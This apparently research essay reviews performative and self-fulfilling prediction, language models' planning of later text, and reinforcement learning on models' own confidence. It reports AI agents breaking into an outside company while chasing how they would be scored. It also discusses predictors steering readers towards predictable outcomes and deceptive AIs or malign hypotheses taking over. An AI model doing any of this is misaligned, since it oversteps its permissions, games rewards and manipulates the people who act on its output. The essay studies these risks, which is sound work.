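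Such a predictor may not announce the fixed point even when a bank has only one. Suppose the risk is 30 per cent plus half the announced figure. The only fixed point is 60 per cent, and retraining would reach it from any start. But announcing about 82 per cent gives the best expected log score, even though the risk is then about 71 per cent.

Suppose instead that the risk is 3 per cent plus 0.95 times the announced figure. The only fixed point is still 60 per cent, and retraining still reaches it, though more slowly. The best-scoring announcement is now 99.6 per cent, and the bank fails 97.6 per cent of the time. An auditor who compared forecasts with failures would find this predictor off by two percentage points and the previous one off by eleven. Yet this predictor has done far more damage, because its announcements have more influence on the outcome. A check on accuracy can't detect this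 kind of manipulation, since the outcomes move with the forecasts.

### How far scoring rules can help

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a performatively optimal forecast is almost never a fixed point. At a fixed point, the forecast already matches the outcomes, so a very small change to it loses almost no accuracy. The same change also alters the outcomes, and if it is small enough, the predictor gains more from this than it loses in accuracy. This gain is the influence term from the previous section. It vanishes at a fixed point only if the forecast has no effect there, or if the expected score is flat at that point, as it is for the log score at 50 per cent. If reactions are drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability of either exception is zero. The theorem does not cover forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

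The paper also gives an upper limit on how inaccurate an optimal forecast can be. For two outcomes, the limit is the steepest slope of f multiplied by about 22 percentage points under the log score, or by 50 points under the quadratic score. In simulations with straight-line reactions, forecasts reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5. The bank with a fixed point at 60 per cent and a slope of 0.5 reaches the limit, with an error of about 11 points.

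The researchers also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score and randomly generated linear reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the announced and resulting probabilities was 0.10, and the average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. Distance means the square root of the summed squared differences. Because the reactions were random, these figures show that large errors are possible with ordinary scoring rules, but not how often they would occur in the world.

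A better scoring rule can solve part of the problem if there are only two outcomes. For any given limit on the slope of f, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a rule that makes the optimal forecast's error as small as one likes. Their rule uses an exponential function, so the stakes rise very steeply with the announced probability. In their example, a human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds, but only a few cents near one-half. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well in one range and badly in another. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the stakes must vary in this way under any rule that achieves such small errors, and that the variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

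Even this rule would not make the predictor indifferent between fixed points. It would prefer either the highest or the lowest, depending on which outcome the rule treats as the first. For the newspaper's bank, the designer could therefore choose between an announcement near 90 per cent and one near 10 per cent. Using this choice to prevent runs requires the designer to know in advance which outcome is desirable. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) observe in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a predictor with incentives to produce the outcomes somebody wants is in effect an agent, which removes the advantage of using a predictor.

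With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the error arbitrarily small for every reaction with a given maximum slope. When the predictor's influence is small, the worst-case error is at least proportional to that influence. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so the solution for two outcomes doesn't apply to it.

Whether the optimal or the stable forecast is preferable depends on its purpose. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimal one typically more desirable because it has the lowest loss. They also describe school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate so that teachers can help them. Those districts would be glad if an alarming prediction turned out wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable forecasts, or fixed points, because people can rely on an accurate probability when making decisions, and because a process that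 merely settles on a fixed point does not select it for a further purpose.

Stability is also easier to verify than optimality. An auditor can release one model, collect the resulting data and check that no other model would fit those data better. To verify optimality, the auditor would have to know what data every alternative model would have produced.

### Reaching a fixed point without aiming for one

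Retraining leads to fixed points because it treats the latest outcomes as given. If the last announcement was p, the best forecast for the outcomes that followed is f(p), so the next announcement is f(p), then f(f(p)), and so on. If this sequence converges to a point where f is continuous, the announcement at that point equals its own result. Gradient descent on observed outcomes moves in the same direction in smaller steps, whereas methods that include the influence term move towards the performative optimum.

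Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, behave much like retraining if no trader is too large. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the market's forecast then ends up near a fixed point. A small trader can barely move the published price and so gains little by trying to influence the event.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gave an even simpler model in the 2019 discussion of John_Maxwell's prize. She assumed that a prediction machine would output a sample, as language models do. Listing a probability for every possible inauguration speech, for example, is not feasible, and the single most likely speech would be atypical of real ones. In her model, the machine announces either A or B. If it announces A, A happens 99 per cent of the time and B happens the other 1 per cent. If it announces B, B always happens.

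The machine treats A and B as occurring with some fixed but unknown probability, without accounting for the effect of its announcements. It estimates that probability from experience and samples its announcement accordingly. Suppose it announces B a fraction q of the time. B then occurs with frequency q + 0.01(1 − q), which is higher than q unless q is already 1. The estimate therefore keeps rising until, in the limit, the machine always announces B. The machine has no preference for B, and A is almost as self-fulfilling, but the 1 per cent difference is enough to produce this result.

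Reaching that limit could take a very long time, though. A machine that relearned the frequency from each large new batch of outcomes would close 1 per cent of the remaining gap per batch and halve it in 69 batches. Kosoy's machine gives every past round equal weight, so new outcomes have less and less effect. On average, it would have to multiply its number of rounds by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, to halve the gap. In practice, luck in the first few rounds would largely determine how often it announced B. A small advantage in self-fulfilment matters much more when developers regularly replace a system's old data.

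Kosoy also suggested that a self-fulfilling prediction could be deliberate, because some of the hypotheses the machine considers might describe agents with goals of their own. Such an agent could predict accurately until the machine gave the hypothesis a lot of weight, then make a prediction meant to have irreversible effects. If that prediction fulfilled itself, the machine would give the hypothesis even more weight. Kosoy thought that a sufficiently powerful predictor would probably come across such hypotheses, in the form of theories that some other agent is simulating its universe. The drift towards B can happen without them.

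The drift can also occur between a machine and a single user. In Demski's example, a person tends to do what the machine predicts, and the two settle into a pattern over many consultations. Demski added that the machine might learn to predict this process and "jump ahead" to predictions near the end point, so that more of the convergence would happen in its computation and less through its interactions with the user. He did not consider this a proper search for fixed points, because its guarantees would be much weaker. But a system could gradually acquire this ability by learning an ordinary pattern in its user's behavior.

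In later notes on his story, Demski warned against assuming that a learning system must end up at a fixed point. A character in the story argues that the machine would have to choose one somehow, but Demski wrote that most algorithms don't settle on one and may go in circles or wander indefinitely. He compared this to fashion, where neckties stayed standard in business for a long time because everyone knew they were standard, while other styles lose their appeal once too many people adopt them.

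Forecasts of bank failure can produce such a cycle. Suppose a low forecast keeps rescuers away and a high one brings them in, so that a forecast of p leads to a failure rate of f(p) = 1 − p. The only fixed point is 50 per cent. If a newspaper starts with a forecast of 10 per cent and then always announces the latest failure rate, its forecasts will alternate between 10 and 90 per cent. If it instead averaged each new failure rate with its last forecast, it would reach 50 per cent after one update. So the size of the update can determine whether a system reaches a fixed point.

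Logical induction, a theoretical algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, finds fixed points by exhaustive search and can explicitly choose among them by some criterion. Demski noted that this takes a great deal of computation and is not typical of machine learning.

A reader of Demski's story suggested another way one fixed point might be chosen over the others. If several forecasting strategies compete, one could gain an advantage by making self-fulfilling predictions of outcomes that its rivals would not forecast, which would make the rivals less accurate. Demski saw problems with this argument and said he was not yet sure how to think about the situation.

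### When the question involves the model's own answer

So far, the predictor has learned from the results of its announcements. A language model trained on fixed text and then asked about the bank has no such results to learn from. Whether it recognises that people will act on its answer is disputed. If it does, it has to predict its own prediction, which depends on what the bank will do, which in turn depends on the prediction.

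The model could cut the regress short by using a simplified picture of itself, which contains a still simpler one, and so on for a few levels. One commenter on the Alignment Forum thought a language model would be more likely to do this than to solve for a fixed point. In the newspaper's bank example, suppose the innermost picture contains only a guess of 50 per cent, and each of three levels above it calculates the risk that would result from announcing the answer of the level below. The model then answers 41 per cent, and the real risk becomes 36.7 per cent. If the innermost guess is 70 per cent, the model answers about 76 per cent.

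This answer is not a fixed point, and its error depends on the number of levels. The innermost guess matters more because it determines whether the model leans towards calm or a run, and training on fixed text does not specify it. Hubinger and colleagues do not consider such approximations necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody knows how a model would choose its starting assumptions.

Alternatively, the model could revise its prediction until it expects the prediction to come true once announced, like Maxwell's system that redrafts its story about the future. Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI trained only on historical data might reason this way. It would not be trying to influence anyone, and the prediction it settled on would depend on the one it started with.

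Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about a model that compares the consistent answers and picks the one that makes its prediction most accurate. Such a model would favour situations whose outcome is nearly certain whatever else happens. They note that highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People could refuse to act on forecasts of disaster, but then the same selection would favour predictable futures that merely seem good to them.

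Refusing to act as predicted may not be in anyone's individual interest. In one example, a model trained on historical market data predicts that share prices will fall. Each shareholder who believes the forecast does better by selling, even though all of them would prefer that nobody sold. Depositors in a bank run are in the same position.

The argument about predictable worlds applies only to a model that already aims at accuracy and accounts for its own influence on the outcome. Consistency alone does not push a model towards the most predictable future. In the newspaper's bank example, two predictions are fixed points with equal log loss, and a model that stopped at the first consistent prediction it found could choose either. But depositors lose as much in a run that follows from an arbitrary starting guess as in one that a model selected for its score.

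### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

One proposed remedy is to ask a question whose answer the prediction cannot affect. The newspaper could ask whether the bank would fail if nobody read the forecast, rather than whether it will fail. The announcement does not affect that event, so f is flat, there is one fixed point, and a proper scoring rule again rewards accurate probabilities. In the prize discussion, a commenter suggested asking a system for the least improbable story in which people without access to any such system find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The answer should be something that people could plausibly have done themselves.

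The forecast will describe a different situation from the one its readers are in. The bank whose risk is 2 per cent plus half the announced figure has a 2 per cent risk if nobody sees a forecast. Publishing that figure raises the risk to 3 per cent. The error is small here, but it grows with the forecast's influence, and the remedy is most needed when that influence is large.

Hubinger and colleagues describe another problem that could arise when a language model is asked to predict text from a world in which people ignore a powerful predictor. People are unlikely to do that, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, for example that a deceptive AI has already taken over. Its answer would then describe what follows in that world, and might contain text written by such an AI.

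One proposal makes an unread forecast less strange by giving people an ordinary reason not to read it. They commit in advance to leaving the output unread if a quantum random number generator produces a certain number, then ask the model about the case in which that number came up. A deceptive AI could not influence a truly random draw. The proposal is closely related to the counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017, an oracle being an AI that only answers questions.

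But a model that predicts text from observations has no guarantee that the draw was random. Its predictions might reflect a chance that somebody tampered with the generator or lied about using one. The people in the predicted world might also become suspicious. If the question assumes a very unlikely draw, they see an event that would be surprising in reality but easy to arrange in a simulation, and they may start to behave as if they were in one.

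Developers could apply the same idea to training. They could withhold a random share of the forecasts from everyone, wait for the outcomes, and compute the loss only on the withheld forecasts. This would remove the incentive to influence readers through forecasts, because nobody would have read the ones being scored. But it would not tell developers how the model will behave when it knows that somebody is reading, and most of the outcomes they collected would go unused.

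Withholding a model's output may not stop it from influencing events if there are other predictors. A second AI might predict what the first would have said and publish that prediction, so that the first model's answer affects the event even though nobody read it. Two models with similar training might also give similar answers, in which case the first could treat the other's influence as its own. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it would probably be necessary to ask about a world with no powerful AI systems. They are somewhat more hopeful about this approach than about asking a model to suppose that people ignore its output, which they are generally pessimistic about.

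A question about the past avoids some of these problems, since a forecast cannot affect what has already happened. Developers could ask about the period between the model's latest training document and its creation. However, the model would still have evidence that somebody built it during that period. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might treat its own existence as fixed and predict only histories that lead to it. It might also predict that it was created earlier than it really was, since the date could differ between histories, and the predicted world would then contain a predictor again.

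## Whether models plan their later text and recognise their own

Asking a model what would happen if nobody read its answer helps only if the model would otherwise have taken readers into account. To steer text deliberately, a network has to represent something about the text that will follow its output and treat that output, at least implicitly, as something that will be used. A network without these abilities could not have picked up the aim of steering by accident, and online training could select for steering only blindly, as the copying step did in Krueger and colleagues' tests. If networks do have these abilities, nobody can argue that they are incapable of steering.

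### Preparing for later tokens

Training on fixed text rewards a transformer for computing things at one token that help it predict later ones. Researchers can often predict words several tokens ahead from a network's activations, but this doesn't prove that the network was preparing for them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the network computes something useless for the current token because it will help with a later one. In breadcrumbs, the computation that helps with the current token also happens to help with later ones.

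To separate the two, they trained some transformers so that later positions could read earlier activations, but the losses at those later positions could not adjust the activations. They call this myopic training.

They first built a task that requires preparation. A small network reads a series of random numbers and at each step has to output either the current number or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. It can produce the sum if it computes and stores each sine when the number arrives, although the sine is no use at that step. When the sum was required 30 per cent of the time, the normally trained network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. When the sum was required only 1 per cent of the time, about nine sines in ten were never needed. The normal network still learned to store them, and its error was 0.096, against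 1.10 for the myopic network.

On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. The researchers trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 nats per token for the normal network, 3.40 for the myopic one, and 5.33 for a network that could see only the current token. Reading the earlier text therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 nats in the normal network and 1.93 in the myopic one.

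They also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsened the normal network's predictions of the current one. They trained another network to predict only the current token, using the normal network's earlier activations. Its loss was 3.26, about 0.02 nats per token lower than the normal network's. This difference measures the trade-off Jermyn had suspected.

In the Pythia models, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. This agrees with the informal experiment in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, which imposed the same restriction. But the Pythia models had already gone through normal training, so some of the gap may exist because larger models had more preparation to unlearn.

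*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, whose loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with normal training. The myopic models represented simple syntax about as well as the normally trained ones, so preparing for later text must have helped with something else.

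Rofin and colleagues identify another way for a network to learn things that don't help it predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions will tend to happen at others too. They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it kept track of squares that were irrelevant to the next move, though less accurately than the relevant ones. Both pre-caching and the shared weights contributed to this.

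Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. They removed its features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond roughly to one concept, and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. The features that mattered mostly for later predictions were less useful for guessing tokens up to five places ahead. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. A network can therefore contain a lot of information about later text without having prepared for it.

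How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar with models trained on path-finding puzzles. Before the first output, the grammar models' computation related mainly to the next few tokens, while the puzzle models' computation also contained much information about later steps. Rhyming verse resembles the puzzles in that the end of a line limits how it can begin.

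### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

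To test whether these features mattered, the Anthropic researchers suppressed both and added a feature for "green" from another poem (Jacopin, 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*). This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a word's feature there made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

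Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme. The model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison that had led up to "rabbit".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word (forward planning) and a context in which the word fits (backward planning). For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and later write it. But "is" would come next whatever the capital's name, so the representation of "Austin" probably didn't cause the model to write "is".

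They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. Byrnes had used the choice between "a" and "an" in 2019 to show that predicting one word can depend on the word after it. The smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. Switching off the models' features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying those features fivefold corrected many failures, even in middle-sized models.

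The same models planned much less in verse. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, disagree. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and concluded that all of them plan. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of first lines with one rhyme, such as "sick", and did the same for first lines with another, such as "pain". They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations at a single token, either the line break or the word before it. In most models, this switched the second line to the other rhyme about as reliably as the model normally rhymed.

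To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from second lines the models had written and asked the models to supply it without seeing the first line. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. This could happen without planning, since a first line about the night may lead to a second line about stars, which suggests "light" even without a need to rhyme. The intervention provides better evidence, because it changed the words before the rhyme while the first line stayed the same. One Gemma model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after the intervention it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

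Jacopin looked for the Anthropic result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and did not find it. Adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break made the model start the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, without affecting the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin interprets this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies, not as a refutation.

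*Where's the Plan?* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tests how well a simple classifier can predict the rhyme word from a network's activations at the line break, compared with later positions. Among the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested, the line break had a clear advantage only in the largest, and models with up to 8 billion weights showed no such advantage.

Some of the conflict may come from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues could intervene at the last word of the first line, and changing the model's representation of that word also changes the sound that the second line must match. A model that retrieved the sound only at the end of the second line would therefore also switch rhymes, without planning. This doesn't explain the changes in the words before the rhyme, so whether small models plan their lines remains unsettled. The evidence for planning is stronger in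 larger models, and today's leading models are probably larger than any of the open models in these studies.

### Why a planned line need not be an easy one

Suppose that, after the line about the carrot, human poets choose "rabbit" 60 per cent of the time and "habit" 40 per cent, and that only poems with "habit" continue with a fixed refrain, which is easier to predict. As in the pyrite and hematite example, the easier continuation doesn't affect an accurate model's choice, so it plans for "rabbit" 60 per cent of the time. A model that steers towards predictable text will choose "habit" more than 40 per cent of the time.

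The rhyme experiments test whether an ending influences the words before it. None of these studies varied how predictable the text after the ending is to see whether the choice of ending changes, which researchers would have to do to detect steering.

A planned rhyme is self-fulfilling in a limited sense. When the model generates text, its representation of "rabbit" helps cause the line to end in "rabbit". But a poem in the training data is already written, so the representation can't change its ending, and training rewards the network for preparing for endings according to how likely they are.

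A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gave an example that distinguishes preparing for later text from steering it. One part of a model has to output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and a weaker part then has to output the eleventh, 89. The first part could encode the ninth number, 34, in the decimals and output 55.0000000000034, so that the second part could add the two. Training on fixed data would not produce this trick, because the second part never receives the decimals, but it would reward a transformer for passing the same hint through its activations.

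### Whether a model knows that it is writing

Hanna and Ameisen note that the features involved in planning seem simply to represent the planned word, and are active in other contexts too. The feature for "accountant" doesn't show whether the network treats the word as its own next choice or as something an unknown author is about to write. This difference matters for deliberate steering, because a network that expects an author to write "accountant" has no choice to make, even if its own output puts the word on the page.

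The evidence that models recognise themselves as the author is much weaker than the evidence for planning. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, larger models often notice that they are generating text rather than predicting an existing document. The essay attributes this to generated text gradually becoming unlike the training documents, a difference the model can detect.

A model could recognise its own text by tracking how often its guesses are correct. Suppose its most likely token is correct 60 per cent of the time in a typical document. The chance of 50 correct guesses in a row in such a document is 0.6⁵⁰, or about 1 in 100 billion, if we treat the guesses as independent. When a program writes the text by always picking the most likely token, every guess is correct, so a network that kept track would have overwhelming evidence that it was not reading an ordinary document.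 Ordinary sampling would leave fainter traces, because it picks unlikely tokens about as often as the model expects them.

If a network concluded that it had written the preceding text, it could infer that its next token would be added to that text. This would give it the second ability needed for steering. But detecting that the text is machine-written is not enough for this inference, since another model might have written it.

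Commenters disagreed about whether models identify themselves as language models without a prompt telling them so. One said they would be very surprised if a model did. Another said they had seen it happen with a larger model but were not allowed to share the outputs. A third said that many users had noticed it in models trained only to predict text, and that a group was trying to measure it. The first commenter asked for a reproducible demonstration, but nobody in the exchange provided one.

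A later commenter objected that training would penalise a model for claiming to be a language model unless the training text contained such claims. This is right for contexts that resemble the training documents. But the claims in dispute appear after the text has drifted away from those documents, where training may have had little direct effect on the output. Many documents also now contain replies from chatbots that identify themselves as AIs, so a model could make such a claim by imitation. A useful test would therefore measure an ability the model could not have copied, such as telling its own text from another model's when topic, length and style are the same.

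### How a repeated sentence keeps itself going

Sampled text can also fulfil a model's predictions without the model planning ahead or recognising that it is writing. The repetition loops mentioned earlier are the clearest example. If a document contains the same sentence ten times in a row, it is probably a song, an error log or a badly copied web page, and an eleventh copy is likely. A good predictor therefore assigns a higher probability to another copy after each repetition. When a program samples from the model, the model generates the copies itself, but they raise the probability of another copy just as copies in a document would.

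Suppose the chance that a repetition stops is 1 in 4 after two copies of a sentence, 1 in 9 after three, 1 in 16 after four, and so on. The chance that it never stops is the product (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) and so on, which equals one half. Half of these loops would therefore never end, even though there is always some chance of stopping. If the chance of stopping stayed at 1 in 4, every loop would eventually end, after three further copies on average.

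A transformer can continue a repeated phrase using a very simple mechanism. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. To make this possible, each position first records which token came before it, and a later position then searches those records. Rofin and colleagues tested a toy task that requires a similar mechanism. Myopically trained networks could not learn it, because they had to store the record at a position where it didn't help with the next prediction. So a network may need to store information in advance to copy text, but it doesn't need to compare possible futures or prefer the predictable one.

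A model's loss on its own output falls as the text becomes more repetitive, so a researcher who measured only that loss could easily mistake a loop for steering. The probability the model gives to the first repetition is more informative. A model that steered towards easy text would start repeating itself more often than documents do in the same context, whereas a model that only falls into loops could give the first repetition the right probability and still get stuck after sampling it.

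### The experiment Byrnes asked for

In 2019, Byrnes asked whether transformers make manipulative predictions. He had in mind a model whose later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether such a model skews its answers to make the text that follows easier to predict. The title of a November 2023 forum post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, refers to the tests in Krueger and colleagues' paper on hidden incentives, which offer a learner better results later in return for worse results now. Byrnes's question calls for a test in which the only benefit of skewing an answer is that the later text is easier to predict.

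A clean version could use documents in which a question has two equally common answers, A and B. After A, the next 100 tokens are always the same, while after B they are drawn at random from 16 symbols, so even a perfect predictor would have a total loss of about 277 nats on them. The researchers train a transformer on these documents and measure the probability it gives to A. They should not use beam search, which would favour A whatever the model had learned. They should also repeat the experiment with the answers swapped, in case the network is biased towards one of the symbols.

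If the argument about fixed text is right, the probability of A should stay close to 50 per cent. Raising it to 60 per cent would add about 0.02 nats to the expected loss on the answer without reducing the loss on the text that follows. A consistent preference for A across many runs and both versions would be hard to reconcile with that argument.

A result of 50 per cent would not rule out an aim that appears only when the model believes its answer will be used. To test for such an aim, researchers could show a language model trained only on fixed text a record of earlier rounds, half with answer A and half with answer B. They would state in one prompt that the model's answer decides which text it reads next, and in the other that a coin toss has already decided. A higher probability of A under the first prompt would be evidence that the aim can arise without selection. The researchers would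 first have to check that the model understands which text follows each answer, since otherwise it could not act on that connection.

Even then, the model might be imitating a person who prefers reading sensible text to noise. Using a string of zeros as the predictable text and random digits as the noise would make both continuations equally dull to a person. Pope's informal observation about prompts suggests varying the character the model plays, too.

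The last part of the experiment would use online training, in which the program samples an answer from the model, adds the matching sequel, and trains the model on the whole text, including the answer. Ordinary gradient descent makes the sampled answer more likely next time. If A and B start out equally likely, these updates cancel out on average, but a single run will drift and, after long enough, will usually be close to always answering A or always answering B. About half the runs should favour A by chance, so a single run that favours A is no evidence of steering.

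The noise after B could still bias the result. It causes larger updates, and because the network uses the same weights for the answer and the sequel, these updates may also shift the probability of the answer. A run that favours B would then be less stable than one that favours A, much as worse forecasts led to larger random changes in Finnveden's thought experiment. A control could use the methods of Rofin and colleagues, who trained networks with separate weights before and after a chosen position, and in some of them also stopped later losses from adjusting earlier computation. If the bias towards A disappears in such a network, it came from training on the sequel.

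In the final runs, the researchers would use reinforcement learning to reward each answer for a low loss on the text that follows it. The possible results would bear on the three positions as follows.

| Condition | Result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed documents | A stays near 50% | Training on fixed text gives no incentive to steer |
| Fixed-text model told that its answer decides the sequel | A more likely than under the coin-toss prompt | The aim can arise without selection |
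| Online training with ordinary gradient descent | Half the runs favour A and half favour B | Feedback alone does not select for easy text |
| Online training that rewards a low later loss | Nearly all runs favour A | Selection begins once training credits an answer for its effects |

Noise makes a sequel hard for any network to predict. A sequel can also be hard to predict because it takes a lot of computation, like the product of two long numbers. A large network might predict such a sequel accurately and a small one might not, so repeating the experiment with multiplication would show whether any preference for A depends on what the particular network can predict.

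## What reinforcement learning on a model's own text selects for

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models with rewards close to the one in the last stage of that experiment. They hoped that rewarding a model for being sure of its own text would make it better at mathematics, and they were not looking for steering.

These methods are forms of reinforcement learning, which developers now commonly apply to chatbots after pretraining, the initial training on fixed text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual loop. The model writes a complete answer to a prompt, a second network trained on people's preferences scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights according to the score. For mathematics or programming, a program can check the answer instead.

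### Crediting a token for what it led to

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions in two tokens. The first is "Checking" or "Obviously", each with probability 0.5, and the second is "yes" or "no". The model is right 80 per cent of the time after "Checking". It writes "yes" 99 per cent of the time after "Obviously", whatever the question, and since "yes" is correct for half the questions, it is right half the time.

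A program samples both tokens and pays a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability of "Checking". Under REINFORCE, the method from the prisoner's dilemma tests, the raw score for "Checking" rises by (1 − p) times the reward when the program has drawn that token, and falls by p times the reward when it has drawn "Obviously". The average update is therefore

p(1 − p) × (average reward after "Checking" − average reward after "Obviously")

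or 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.075. "Checking" becomes more common because of the token that tends to follow it. Training on fixed documents could not have this effect.

Now suppose the reward is the log probability that the model gave to the second token. This reward averages −0.50 after "Checking", where the model is unsure, and −0.06 after "Obviously". The average update is 0.25 × (−0.50 + 0.06), or about −0.11, so training favours "Obviously", the opening that leads to worse answers and more predictable text.

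The same reward would make Byrnes's worry about solar cells come true. If training rewards a model with the log probability of its whole text, a text that begins with "hematite" gets a reward of −1.61 and one that begins with "pyrite" gets −7.42, so the model learns to say "hematite".

When a model samples an answer, its earlier tokens become part of the data for its later ones, and the policy gradient includes the influence term that ordinary training omits. The term normally covers only effects within the answer, because the prompts come from a fixed list and the model is rewarded before anyone acts on what it wrote. But if the model uses search engines or talks to people before it is scored, the term also covers its effects on their replies.

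### Predictable text as a by-product of good answers

When training rewards good answers, predictability itself earns no reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a known formula for the model that maximizes the reward minus this penalty. The formula multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original ratio. If every text about solar cells earned the same reward, the model would still produce "pyrite" six times in ten.

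The formula also shows why a model trained this way becomes easy to predict. If β = 0.1 and one answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0, training would raise that answer's probability from an initial 1 per cent to 99.6 per cent. The model's output would then be almost certain, although no part of the reward measured certainty.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in real models. The researchers compared the Llama 2 and OLMo base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions tuned on human preferences. The tuned versions were worse at predicting web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and also chatbot conversations, which resemble the text they had been tuned to write. They still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection of text.

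The tuned models typically gave their most likely next token a probability of nearly 0.9 when reading their own text, compared with well below 0.7 for base models reading theirs. On text written by people, the tuned models were slightly less confident than the base models.

Li and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, 60 of the tuned model's 100 answers to a prompt contained the same sequence of ten words or word pieces. Phrases recurred in the same order across answers, with more varied text between them. The researchers call these phrases anchor spans and compare them to an outline that the model fills in. The base model's answers did not show this pattern, even when the researchers restricted its sampling so that both models used a similar variety of short phrases.

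"Predicting vs. Acting: A Trade-off Between World Modeling & Agent Modeling" argues that anchor spans are useful to the model and not just a side effect. A system that writes a long answer has to rely on its own later steps, and it can only plan around steps it can foresee. On this view, a successful agent will make itself predictable, and it may unavoidably become somewhat worse at prediction in general.

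That argument applies only where unpredictable text leads to worse results. Suppose a model can open an essay with an outline that always earns a reward of 0.7, or with an anecdote that leads to 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The anecdote averages 0.6, so training favours the outline. If the anecdote led to many different endings that all earned 0.7, training would favour neither opening. Li and colleagues did not test whether tuned models avoid openings that lead to varied but equally good endings, and the formula would also predict their results for a model that merely concentrates on high-scoring answers.

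They trained a linear classifier to predict upcoming tokens from a model's activations, and it did better on tuned models writing their own text. But base models' activations also predicted the tuned models' text better than the tuned models' activations predicted the base models' text. This favours the simpler explanation, since much of the advantage seems to come from the tuned models' text being easy to predict rather than from a special ability to look ahead.

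Later studies of other models found the same rise in confidence. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for correct answers to mathematics problems, and it still became significantly more confident in its own text. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites an analysis by Cui and colleagues that traces the loss of uncertainty to the covariance between how likely a choice already was and how much better than average it scored. When likely choices tend to score well, training makes them even more likely, without planning. These results support the idea that the rise in confidence is a by-product, but they do not rule out Li and colleagues' account. They also do not address the loss of general predictive ability, which Li and colleagues measured in only two model families.

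METR, an AI evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that when OpenAI agents broke into an outside company in July 2026, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how a program would score them. This finding concerns reward rather than prediction.

### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Correct answers are expensive to collect, and for very hard problems nobody may have them. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced them with a score called self-certainty. At each token, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and it averages this over the answer:

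self-certainty = −(1/n) Σ (1/V) Σ ln(V × p)

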